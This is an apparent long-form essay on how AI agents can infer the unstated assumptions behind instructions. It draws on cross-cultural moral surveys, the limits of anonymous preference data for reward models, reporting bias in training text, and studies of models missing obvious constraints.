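The assumptions people share most widely may be too obvious for anyone to write down. Searle's diner assumes that the waiter will not set his steak in concrete, but he would not think to submit this as an example of common sense, and it would not appear in a campaign email. A collection of claims that people thought worth stating will leave out many such assumptions. Whiting and Watts's results are therefore good evidence that people disagree about much of what they call common sense, but much weaker evidence about how often people would disagree on the assumptions an ordinary instruction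 depends on.

### Rules that societies praise

Instructions also rely on rules of conduct, and here the evidence covers much more of the world. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living and working together. The theory predicts that every society will consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess.

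They then searched ethnographic records (anthropologists' written accounts) of 60 societies for moral judgments of these behaviours. The judgments were uniformly favourable. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they appeared equally often in every region of the world. Not all seven were found in all 60 societies, but a missing rule may only mean that the anthropologist did not write about it.

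The finding supports assuming that the agent should not charge the manager's lunch to another company, since that would violate respect for possession. It helps much less with harder cases, because evidence that people praise a rule does not show how they apply it. For example, nearly everyone may believe in reciprocity, but societies disagree about revenge. Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge and 90 of 168 societies, just over half, accepted vengeance by a kin group as legitimate.

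Fair division raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If two firms host the visitors together, both will agree that they should split the bill fairly. But one may take that to mean half each, while the other may want its share to depend on how many of its own people ate.

The rules can also conflict. Suppose the manager's brother runs a café and she wants the agent to order from it. Helping relatives is good, but so is loyalty to the firm, which has a list of approved suppliers. Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it interferes with a larger one, as when thieves are loyal to each other while robbing a bank. Even if they are right, the agent would still need to know whether this firm considers an order from the café a harmless favour or a breach of trust.

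### Sacrificing a bystander

The rule against harming bystanders is about as widely shared as any, but people disagree about it when the harm would save someone else, even when it is clear who the bystander is. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues studied this in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), using three versions of the trolley problem that 70,000 people answered online in ten languages.

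In all three versions, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a man can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person on the way. In Footbridge, the man would have to push a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path. In every country, more people accepted the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge. The averages across countries were 81%, 72% and 51%.

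Whiting and Watts's formula for consensus would turn those averages into 0.62, 0.44 and 0.02. People around the world rank the three cases in the same order, but they are split almost evenly on whether to push the person off the bridge. An agent can learn from a shared ranking which of two options people will find worse, but not whether either is acceptable.

Countries also differed in how readily people accepted a sacrifice. Acceptance was low in China and Japan and high in the United States, and it was higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because endorsing the sacrifice makes a person look less trustworthy, which does more harm where lost friends are hard to replace. Laws on killing are also partly shared. Every culture forbids some forms of homicide, but cultures differ over what counts as self-defence or provocation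 and which crimes deserve execution.

The participants chose to take part and were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young, educated internet users in different countries may resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbours, which would make the world look more uniform than it is. *Small-scale utilitarianism* provides some evidence from a very different group, a farming population in Nicaragua, which also showed high acceptance of such sacrifices.

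### Everyday conduct

Norms of everyday behaviour are more relevant to most instructions, such as the lunch order, than judgements about killing are. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) studied these norms across 90 societies. They asked 25,422 people to rate the appropriateness of 150 combinations of behaviour and situation on a six-point scale. The combinations paired 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing, kissing or using a phone, with ten situations, including a funeral, a library, a workplace and a bus.

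Average ratings depended far more on the situation than on the society. This suggests that when an agent arranges a meal for visitors, the setting, such as a party or a job interview, may matter more than which country the visitors come from. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that someone who moves abroad and wonders whether an everyday act is acceptable will usually find much the same answer as at home.

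The researchers also asked whether the main objection to each act would be that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate, or that it made no sense. They split the societies in half by how much weight people gave to individual welfare and freedom, as opposed to loyalty, authority and purity. The two halves agreed closely about which objection applied to which act, with correlations of 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. People in both halves thought kissing in a job interview was vulgar and laughing out loud in a library was inconsiderate.

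Societies differed in how much weight they gave each objection. The more individualistic ones were more permissive overall and more tolerant of vulgarity, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. An agent that knows why people might object to something could therefore still misjudge whether they would.

Norms had also changed little in the two decades since an earlier survey of some of the same societies. Crying in front of others had become more acceptable by about half a point on the six-point scale, and arguing less acceptable by about a third of a point. This suggests that models trained on old text can still be fairly accurate about everyday manners.

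These are averages, however, and two countries can have the same average even when people within each country disagree. The participants were convenience samples with a mean age of 27, and more than half were students, although the samples' values tracked those in representative surveys. The study also lacked some data where one might expect the sharpest differences. To meet local requirements, the researchers dropped the questions about kissing from the Saudi survey and those about kissing and flirting from the Kuwaiti one.

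The findings are also limited to everyday behaviours, which *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* defines as conscious acts that some people do regularly, that most people could do, and that are possible almost anywhere. This definition includes eating but excludes most of the jobs people give to agents, such as choosing a menu for eight strangers on the firm's money.

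### What an agent can treat as shared

The evidence is strongest for plain facts about the physical world. An agent can assume without being told that hot food goes cold, that the visitors cannot eat a lunch that arrives after they leave, and that twelve people need more food than eight. Whiting and Watts tested such facts only on Americans, but there is little reason to think the facts differ elsewhere.

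The evidence also supports treating the basic rules of cooperation as shared, as long as the case is clear and no other rule conflicts with them. Taking another company's money to pay for lunch and cheating the caterer are clear cases. The same goes for common manners in familiar places. For example, mourners almost anywhere would recognize that an agent had broken a norm if it sent a courier into a funeral to shout the name on an order.

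The agent can assume that people will object to harm, and that they will usually object more when someone uses the victim as a means to an end. But it can't assume they agree on how much good would justify a given harm, so it has no worldwide consensus to rely on when it must weigh one person's safety against another's convenience.

None of these studies shows that 99% of individuals hold a particular norm. Curry and colleagues counted societies, Eriksson and colleagues averaged ratings, and Awad and colleagues surveyed whoever visited their website. They also didn't ask people to choose between an AI system's responses, as a five-country study has done. When a mistake could seriously hurt someone, the reason for caution has to be the harm itself, because these studies cannot provide that degree of certainty.

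An agent can't settle much of the lunch order from this evidence, which gives no reason to think that people agree on what "cheap" means, whether visitors expect a hot meal, how much food is generous or wasteful, or whether a brother's café is a suitable supplier. Many people may agree on one of these points, and the manager may agree with them, but the typical person in her population disagreed with the majority on about one claim in five.

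## What pooled data can and cannot reveal about differences between people

Suppose a caterer offers office managers in two towns a choice between a hot lunch and a cold one. In town A, every manager picks the hot lunch 70% of the time, depending on her mood. In town B, 70% of managers always pick the hot lunch and the other 30% never do. If each manager chooses once and the caterer keeps no names, the records from both towns look the same, with about 70 hot lunches in every 100. A million more records of this kind would make the caterer surer of the 70% but would not show whether individual managers vary from day to day or differ from one another.

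The caterer should treat the two towns differently, though. In town A, a hot lunch is the best guess for everyone, and the caterer has nothing more to learn about any one manager. In town B, that guess is always wrong for the same 30% of managers, so the caterer could get every order right by finding out once who they are.

Two choices from each manager, kept together, are enough to tell the towns apart:

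| Two choices by the same manager | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Hot both times | 49% | 70% |
| One of each | 42% | 0% |
| Cold both times | 9% | 30% |

Records like these are linked data, meaning the caterer can tell which choices came from the same person. Anonymous data don't show which choices belong together. If the caterer put all the order slips in one box with no names on them, 70% of the slips would again be for hot lunches in either town.

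Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) generalize this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. They measure how often two different people disagree and how often one person, asked twice, gives different answers. Two managers picked at random disagree 42% of the time in both towns. A manager in town A contradicts her own earlier choice just as often, but a manager in town B never does. The gap between the two rates, which is zero in town A and 42 points in town B, measures lasting differences between people. (It is exactly half the variance of people's average answers, if hot counts as +1 and cold as −1.) They also prove that no test on anonymous choices can reveal these differences. Any rule the caterer uses to guess which town the slips came from will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two.

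A town where most managers are indifferent could produce the same 70%. Suppose 40% of managers always want the hot lunch and the other 60% do not care, so they in effect toss a coin when the order form makes them choose. Half of the indifferent managers would pick the hot lunch, bringing the total to 70%. With linked choices, the caterer could distinguish this town from the other two, because 30% of its managers would give one answer of each kind. But the caterer could not tell that those managers were indifferent, since a town where everyone has some preference, weak or strong, could give the same pairs. For that, the form needs a "no preference" box. Indifference matters for instructions because an agent does not need to learn a manager's taste in bread if she has never thought about it.

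### How many answers each person has to give

Two choices per person can measure how much people differ, but not how those differences are distributed. Suppose half the managers in one town pick the hot lunch 90% of the time and half pick it 50% of the time. In another town, four fifths pick it 80% of the time and one fifth pick it 30% of the time. In both towns, managers order hot lunches 70% of the time on average, and 53% would pick hot twice in a row, but only the second town has managers who usually want a cold lunch. A third choice from each manager starts to distinguish the towns, because 42.7% would pick hot three times in the first and 41.5% in the second.

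Tian, Kong and Valiant proved the general rule in *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017), which treats the choices as tosses of many coins with different biases. With *t* tosses of each coin, the results depend only on the first *t* moments of the biases, meaning the average bias, the average squared bias and so on up to the *t*th power. Populations that share those moments cannot be told apart, however many coins there are.

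*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that developers can rank options by how much people value them on average without collecting an impractical number of answers from each person. The number needed per person grows only logarithmically as the gap between options shrinks, so a gap ten times smaller requires a fixed number of extra answers from each person, not ten times as many. Real datasets may still have too few answers per person. Aiyer and Shao cite an early dataset from LMArena, the site where users compare unnamed models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each on average.

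These results all assume that a person's answers are independent of one another given her tastes. Someone who remembers a recent answer may repeat it to be consistent, and then the managers of town A would start to look like the managers of town B. A developer who wants to measure lasting differences should probably leave some time between questions.

### Hidden context and Borda count

In the caterer's box of slips, each manager's identity is hidden context because it affected the choice but was not recorded. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) also count the day of the week, lapses of judgment, and the instructions people were following as hidden context. If some people judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful, and a developer mixes their answers without labels, the question each person answered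 is hidden context too.

A reward model has to give each response one score, so it must combine the judgments of people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training does this by a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose five managers rank three lunches. Three put the buffet first, the platter second and the sandwiches last. The other two put the platter first, the sandwiches second and the buffet last. The buffet earns 6 points, the platter 7 and the sandwiches 2, so the platter wins even though most managers like the buffet best.

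The count can also be read as a win rate. Each lunch is compared with two others on each of five ballots, which makes ten comparisons, and the platter wins seven of them. Reward models use this form, where a response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another response.

The theorem follows from the way training adjusts scores. Each set of scores predicts how many comparisons each response will win. If a response wins more than predicted, raising its score reduces the total penalty, and if it wins fewer, lowering its score does. Training settles when the predicted and actual wins match for every response. A response that wins more comparisons in total than another must then have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each response any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

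Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose, with invented values, that 80% of users each lose one point when the information appears, and the other 20% each gain twenty because they learn how to pay for college. Showing the information gains 3.2 points per user on average, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it lower. The comparisons recorded that a poor student preferred the information, but not how much it mattered to her.

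Ranking by win rate is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it gives the same order as average value when hidden context makes people's valuations vary in the same way for every response. The grant information breaks that condition because rich and poor users differ far more over its value than over the value of other content. Playing down strong feelings is also not always bad. They point out that a system that catered to whoever cared most could be dangerous, because fanatics have strong preferences too.

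### Why better methods do not recover the average

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no training method can reliably rank responses by their average value to people from comparisons alone, without information about the people who made the comparisons. The paper calls this value reward, and economists call it utility. The result holds even with only two responses and two types of people.

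Anonymous choices can look the same in two groups even when the right ranking of the options differs. In one hypothetical town, every manager picks the hot lunch over the cold one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which relates choice rates to differences in value, the hot lunch is worth 0.41 more to each of them. In a second town, three quarters of managers pick the hot lunch 80% of the time, and the rest pick it 0.1% of the time. The hot lunch again gets 60% of the choices, but it is worth 1.39 more than the cold lunch to the first group and 6.91 less to the second, which averages to 0.69 less.

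Shirali and colleagues also prove a slightly narrower result about whether a developer can estimate how much people differ. An M-estimator is a method that picks the value that minimizes a total penalty over the data. No M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance between people from anonymous comparisons, which means its estimate need not approach the right answer however much data it has. Most practical machine learning methods are M-estimators, including the usual way of fitting a reward model.

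Linking pairs of judgments made by the same person removes this obstacle. In the example of the two towns, the variance in managers' probability of choosing a hot lunch is the share of managers who chose hot twice minus the square of the overall share of hot lunches. This is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0 in town A and 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 in town B. The developer doesn't have to ask anyone the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues would train a second model on pairs of different questions that the same person answered, then use it to predict how one person would answer a single question on two occasions. The developer needs to know that two answers came from the same person, but not who that person is.

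Converting that figure into a variance in utility requires an approximation that works well when people differ a little. It fails in a place like town B, where each manager always makes the same choice, because the Bradley–Terry model can explain such consistency only with infinitely strong preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. They tested it on a public dataset where half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labels showing which were which. In one version, hidden context accounted for an estimated 47% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on all the data, compared with 11% for the helpfulness half alone and 23% for the harmlessness half. Ordinary training on the mixed data produced a reward model that scored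 the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Judging each response by the low end of its spread cut this to 13% in the best version, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

Anonymous comparisons can show where judgments conflict, but not whether people disagree with each other or each person is torn between the options. A town where people disagree and a town where each person is torn can produce the same pooled choices, and a method that sees only those choices must give the same answer for both.

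Recording how long people take to choose can partly make up for not knowing which choices came from the same person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person's leaning drifts at random until it reaches a threshold, and a strong preference reaches it sooner. If everyone has the same threshold, choices and times together reveal the population's average preference, even when each anonymous person chooses only once. Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times, although they would be easy to collect. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) estimates the same average from choices alone, but according to Aiyer and Shao it has to assume that people's differences are symmetric. Both methods improve the estimate of the average, but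 a caterer who knew the exact average for town B would still not know which managers wanted a cold lunch.

### How the middle option wins

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which ranking by win rate favours something that hardly anyone wants. Three equally common types of reader compare summaries of different lengths. The table gives the utility of each length to each type, with the win rates that follow from the Bradley–Terry model:

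| Summary | Readers who want it long | Readers who want it short | Readers who mildly prefer medium | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest win rate. Against a short summary, for instance, it wins 73% of the time among readers who want length, 73% among those who mildly prefer medium, and only 5% among those who want brevity, for an average of just over 50%. One group's mild preference counts as much as another's moderate preference, and the third group's strong preference can't make up the difference because a win rate can't exceed 100%.

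A developer would need around 100,000 comparisons to distinguish a lead of 0.3 points from chance. The lead grows when people choose more consistently. If readers always picked the length they preferred, medium would win two thirds of its comparisons, though the order of the average utilities would stay the same.

A developer who had to choose one length for everybody could still defend medium, because it gives every type of reader something, while either of the other lengths gives two types nothing. Shirali and colleagues argue for preferring the average, though more on grounds of measurement than of fairness. Only gaps in value affect choices, so making every summary ten points more valuable to one type of reader would not change that type's choices. Preference data therefore can't determine what a rule such as "help the worst-off type" would choose, but the order of the averages stays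 the same under such a shift. Shirali and colleagues accept that how to weigh people against each other is a question for society and policy.

For an agent with one principal, the more informative comparison is with a system that knows which type of reader it is serving. That system could score 4 with readers who want length, 4 with those who want brevity and 1 with the rest, for an average of 3. No single length for everyone averages more than 1.33. Most of the loss in this example comes from not knowing the reader, and choosing the best compromise recovers only a little of it. The same would happen to managers who wanted either the cheapest possible lunch or one that would impress a client, if they all got the same mid-priced platter.

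Win rates also depend on which options people compared. Using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different groups valued each answer. They found that comparing some answers more often than others could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top answer for 136. If a developer mostly showed people expensive lunches alongside sandwiches, and rarely alongside each other, that could affect which lunch the model ranked highest.

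In a more realistic test, anonymous labels did only modest damage. Shirali and colleagues took a real set of chatbot conversations and replaced the human judgments with those of three types of simulated annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the average utility in 89.6% of test cases. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%.

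### How much average utility pooled choices can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure a training method's worst-case performance. They define the method's distortion as the best average utility any system could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 2 means it can lose half the available utility.

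Their results depend on a number β, which measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities. Utilities run from 0 to 1. When β is 5, someone for whom one option is worth 1 and the other 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If each person contributes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. The second fraction is close to 1 unless β is small, so the limit is roughly β/2.

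Their proof uses a minority with one strong preference. For example, with β = 5, a caterer offers a hundred lunches, and a fifth of the guests can eat only one particular lunch. That lunch is worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, while each of the other lunches is worth 0 to them and 0.1 to everyone else. The special lunch has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others 0.08. But the minority's near-certain votes for the special lunch almost exactly balance the majority's mild preference against it, so it wins about half its comparisons. The other lunches tie with one another, so the data gives the caterer no better way to find the special lunch than picking at random.

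Some methods do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, reaches at least about β when β is large and the developer lets training change the model freely. In practice, developers penalise a model for straying far from its original behaviour, and the worst case then grows exponentially with β. This happens because people may have mostly compared responses that the model hardly ever gives, which leaves the scores unreliable for the responses it does give. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, trains a model to produce responses that people would choose at least half the time over those of any rival, and its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum.

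These are constructed worst cases, so they do not estimate what any existing chatbot loses. But they show that small datasets don't explain the loss, because Gölz and colleagues let the number of people go to infinity. The lower limit for every method also assumes that each person answers only once. If several answers from each person were linked, a sufficiently clever method might detect that the guests who chose the special lunch keep choosing it, but the voting rules that most theorists favour would not.

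### Why pooled data cannot settle one principal's assumption

The problems so far have concerned what a developer can learn about a population. Suppose that all of them were solved, and a model knew exactly how many people hold each assumption and which assumptions go together. An agent that served one principal would still face a limit, which follows from four premises:

1. Pooled data fix at most a distribution over assumptions, meaning how common each one is among people in general or among those who use particular words.
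2. Two principals with conflicting assumptions can send the same words.
3. A system that has only those words to go on treats both principals alike.
4. When two assumptions conflict, no single action satisfies both.

It follows that the system fails at least one of the two principals.

The first premise includes "at most" because anonymous comparisons determine even less. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that such data encode an aggregate distribution of choices, whether or not any single set of scores fits them. The second premise is hard to deny for the lunch order, since "keep it cheap" could come from a manager whose limit is seven dollars a head or from one who would be ashamed to spend less than twelve.

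An agent that cannot tell two people with opposite preferences apart will sometimes fail at least one of them, even if it chooses at random. Suppose one manager insists on a hot lunch and another on a cold one, and the agent orders hot with probability *r*. It fails the second manager with probability *r* and the first with probability 1 − *r*, so the two failure rates always add up to 100%. If 70% of managers want a hot lunch and the agent cannot tell which ones, it does best by always ordering hot, which is wrong for the other 30%. More data of the same kind will make the 70% estimate more precise but will not reduce the 30% error rate.

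The argument fails where people agree. If every manager expects the agent to pay the caterer, no two principals conflict on that point, so the second premise is false. If one manager in a thousand disagrees, the agent is wrong one time in a thousand, which may be good enough. The limit therefore applies to idiosyncratic assumptions, and it matters more when people are more evenly divided.

An agent can sometimes get around the fourth premise by choosing an action that suits both principals. A vegetarian lunch without nuts fits many diets, and a mix of hot and cold dishes might satisfy both managers, if the budget allows. Asking each manager what she wants also treats both alike and works for both, but it interrupts them. The third premise is false if the agent has information beyond the words of the request, such as the manager's past orders or a note about her budget. But those are facts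 about this manager, and no amount of data from other people would contain them.

### Whether wording gives the author away

The premise that the system has only the words may understate how much the words reveal. Pretraining text comes in whole documents, most of them by a single author, so one blog post may mention an office manager's budget, her city and her opinion of wraps. Because such documents link facts about the same person, a model can learn which assumptions tend to go together. The way someone phrases an order might then tell the model a good deal about who she is.

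A person's writing can reveal who they are. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could match many pseudonymous online accounts to their authors from their style, interests and the details they let slip. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined style measurements with a language model's reasoning to attribute news articles to their writers with high accuracy. Developers are wrong to treat text as anonymous just because it has no name on it.

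An instruction usually provides much less evidence. The manager's order is nine words long, while the researchers had whole articles or histories of posts, and even then Lermen and colleagues left many authors unmatched. The main difficulty would remain even with a longer message, because those experiments tested whether a model could tell who wrote something, while the agent needs to know what the writer takes for granted. A cue in the wording helps only as far as it correlates with the assumption in question. British spelling may be excellent evidence that a manager is British, but it doesn't help predict whether the manager wants a hot lunch if British and American managers want hot food equally often.

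Even a real correlation may not improve the agent's choice. Suppose 70% of managers want a hot lunch, and the use of a certain phrase divides them into two equal groups, in which 80% and 60% want one. A hot lunch is still the better guess for both groups, so the agent is still wrong for 30% of managers overall. If the shares were 95% and 45%, the agent would order cold for the second group, and its overall error rate would fall to 25%. To eliminate errors, it would need a cue that separated the two kinds of manager perfectly. Experiments would have to show how closely such cues track people's assumptions in practice.

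An agent could also use the wording to identify the manager and then look her up. If she had once written online that her limit was twelve dollars a head, the agent would know what "cheap" meant to her, at least when she wrote that. But it would have learned this from her own statement, and by working out who she was, which she might well resent. Few office managers have stated such a limit online.

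## Why shared assumptions can be missing from training data

When people disagree, an agent that knows only what people in general assume will get some principals wrong. That limit hardly matters for assumptions nearly everyone shares, but a model trained on aggregate data can still miss them. It can only learn an assumption that leaves some trace in the data, and people may share an assumption so completely that nobody mentions it.

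### What people leave out of writing

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), used the term reporting bias for the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text, found 934,721 mentions implying that people have eyes, but only 1,568 implying that they have spleens. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Motorcycles in the United States crashed about 650 times as often per mile as planes in 2006, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

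Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why shared assumptions can be missing from text. People leave out what their readers already know or can easily infer, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, and they prefer to write about what interests people. Reviewers will mention that a caterer brought lunch an hour late, but hardly any will mention that the caterer brought it to the right building. A program that counted such statements would classify caterers as usually late.

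Some unstated assumptions show up in text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses usually break. A complaint that the caterer forgot the forks shows that lunches normally come with forks. But some knowledge is so basic that people hardly ever state it, such as the fact that nobody can grab something out of reach. Gordon and Van Durme thought reporting bias might, at worst, limit how much human knowledge anyone could learn from text.

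### Whether larger models fill the gaps

For simple facts, larger models have largely overcome the problem. Google's collection of digitised books mentions green bananas more often than yellow ones, and RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, ranked green as the most likely colour for most bananas. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models on 198 objects, each with one typical colour. Picking the colour that most often appeared next to the object's name in books gave the right answer for 44% of them, and the small models did no better. The largest version of GPT-3 got 82% right after seeing five examples. Larger models can apparently recover the missing facts from text, perhaps because they make better use of long passages or of words like "most".

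*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that impossible events hardly appear in text, so models correctly treat them as improbable, but unlikely events appear often because they are newsworthy. A model may therefore be better at ruling out a steak set in concrete than at judging how often lunch arrives late.

In one recent study of models that combine images and text, size did not help. People who post a photograph are more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the spectators. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) predicted that captions would seldom mention positions, numbers, what is absent, or what happens before and after. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, described positions, whereas the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

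They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, trained with different amounts of data and computing power. Larger scale did not improve the models' grasp of positions or of before and after, and it barely helped with negation. Counting improved, but too slowly to reach human performance at any practical size. The main versions scored about 12% on negation, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Adding translated captions from other languages did not help either, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out the same things. For example, someone who posts a picture of a sandwich rarely mentions that it contains no nuts, even though that would matter to a guest with an allergy.

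Colours may be easier because a model can combine what it has learned elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues point out that black looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". More of the same data seems to help only if a model can infer the missing fact from things people do mention.

Asking people for different information can help fill gaps in training data. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions of COCO, a standard image dataset, only two captions used negation and two described what came before or after. When people were asked to include these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Asking for counts and positions produced more of those but few mentions of time, and requiring longer captions mostly produced more of what people already included. Developers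 therefore have to notice what is missing before they can ask for it. Captions written by a language model had similar gaps, since the model had learned from human writing.

These results may not hold for today's models. Several commercial models from 2024 already did far better, but their developers did not publish the training data that might explain why.

### Knowing an assumption without using it

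A model may also know a fact and fail to apply it. In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four told him to walk, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that commentators connected the mistake to the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting an AI system to identify which unstated facts matter.

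*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) introduces 1,145 questions that hide an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with the plan in 55% of cases. The researchers selected questions that a strong model had failed, so the results do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The researchers also asked four of the models about the relevant fact on its own in cases where those models had gone along with the plan. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

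Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but the way the task was posed suppressed it. Their evidence only partly supports this, because they repeated only the questions where the model had detected the problem and complied anyway. They did not test whether models had the knowledge when they failed to detect the problem.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has used the assumption either, because a model that always says "drive" will pass the car-wash test. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested ten models on 100 pairs of questions that differed by only a few words. In one pair, the first question involved a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the second a lamp. When the unstated constraint applied, the models chose the action that respected it in 80% to 100% of trials. But they also chose that action in 12% to 39% of trials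 where the constraint was absent, compared with 10% for human raters. An agent with this habit might sensibly pay for delivery of twelve hot meals, but also pay for delivery of a packet of biscuits from the shop downstairs.

The two studies got different results when they tried to fix the problem with prompts. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check whether a plan was feasible greatly improved its score. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably made a model better at telling when a constraint applied. Every question in the first study contained a trap, so its results can't show whether the prompt helped models recognize traps or just made them more likely to assume one. More text about what car washes are for is unlikely to help a model that has already learned this. Training on paired examples, where the assumption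 applies in only one of the two, seems more promising, although neither study tested it.

### Choosing only from the responses on offer

Preference comparisons have another gap, because people can choose only among the responses they see. Suppose a model suggests four plans for the visitors' lunch, and none includes asking about allergies. People will choose the plan with the best food, and their votes won't show that nearly all of them would have wanted the model to ask.

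*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how narrow the choice of responses can be. Its Community Alignment study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers prepared three of the responses to express different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's usual answer.

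The analysis used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, a traditional reply might draw on the person's faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. The other scale runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

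People within each country varied widely on both scales. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell at the secular and self-expressive ends. The study reports that the models matched 41% of human preferences, meaning that 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both. These figures are approximate because an AI judge scored the models' answers, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of test responses.

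Developers usually produce candidates by having a model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, four such answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. To see why repeating the process is inefficient, suppose that every answer has the same 4% chance of being traditional. The chance that at least one of four is traditional is then

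$$1 - 0.96^4 \approx 15\%$$

Raising this to 60% would take about 23 answers per prompt, which is far more than most people would read. Making word choice more random did not reliably help, because a model can express the same values in many different words.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask one model for four responses together and tell it that the responses should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The sets included a traditional option 60% of the time and a survival-oriented one 53% of the time, although the instruction named neither value. The models could evidently write such responses but seldom did by default.

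The change also affected what models could learn. The researchers used an AI judge to imitate people who favoured one particular value, then trained models on its choices. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models expressed that value better than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied candidates from a single model, the figure rose to between 70% and 90%. The judge had simpler preferences than real people, but the researchers used the same judge in every condition, so the comparison between ways of producing candidates is fair.

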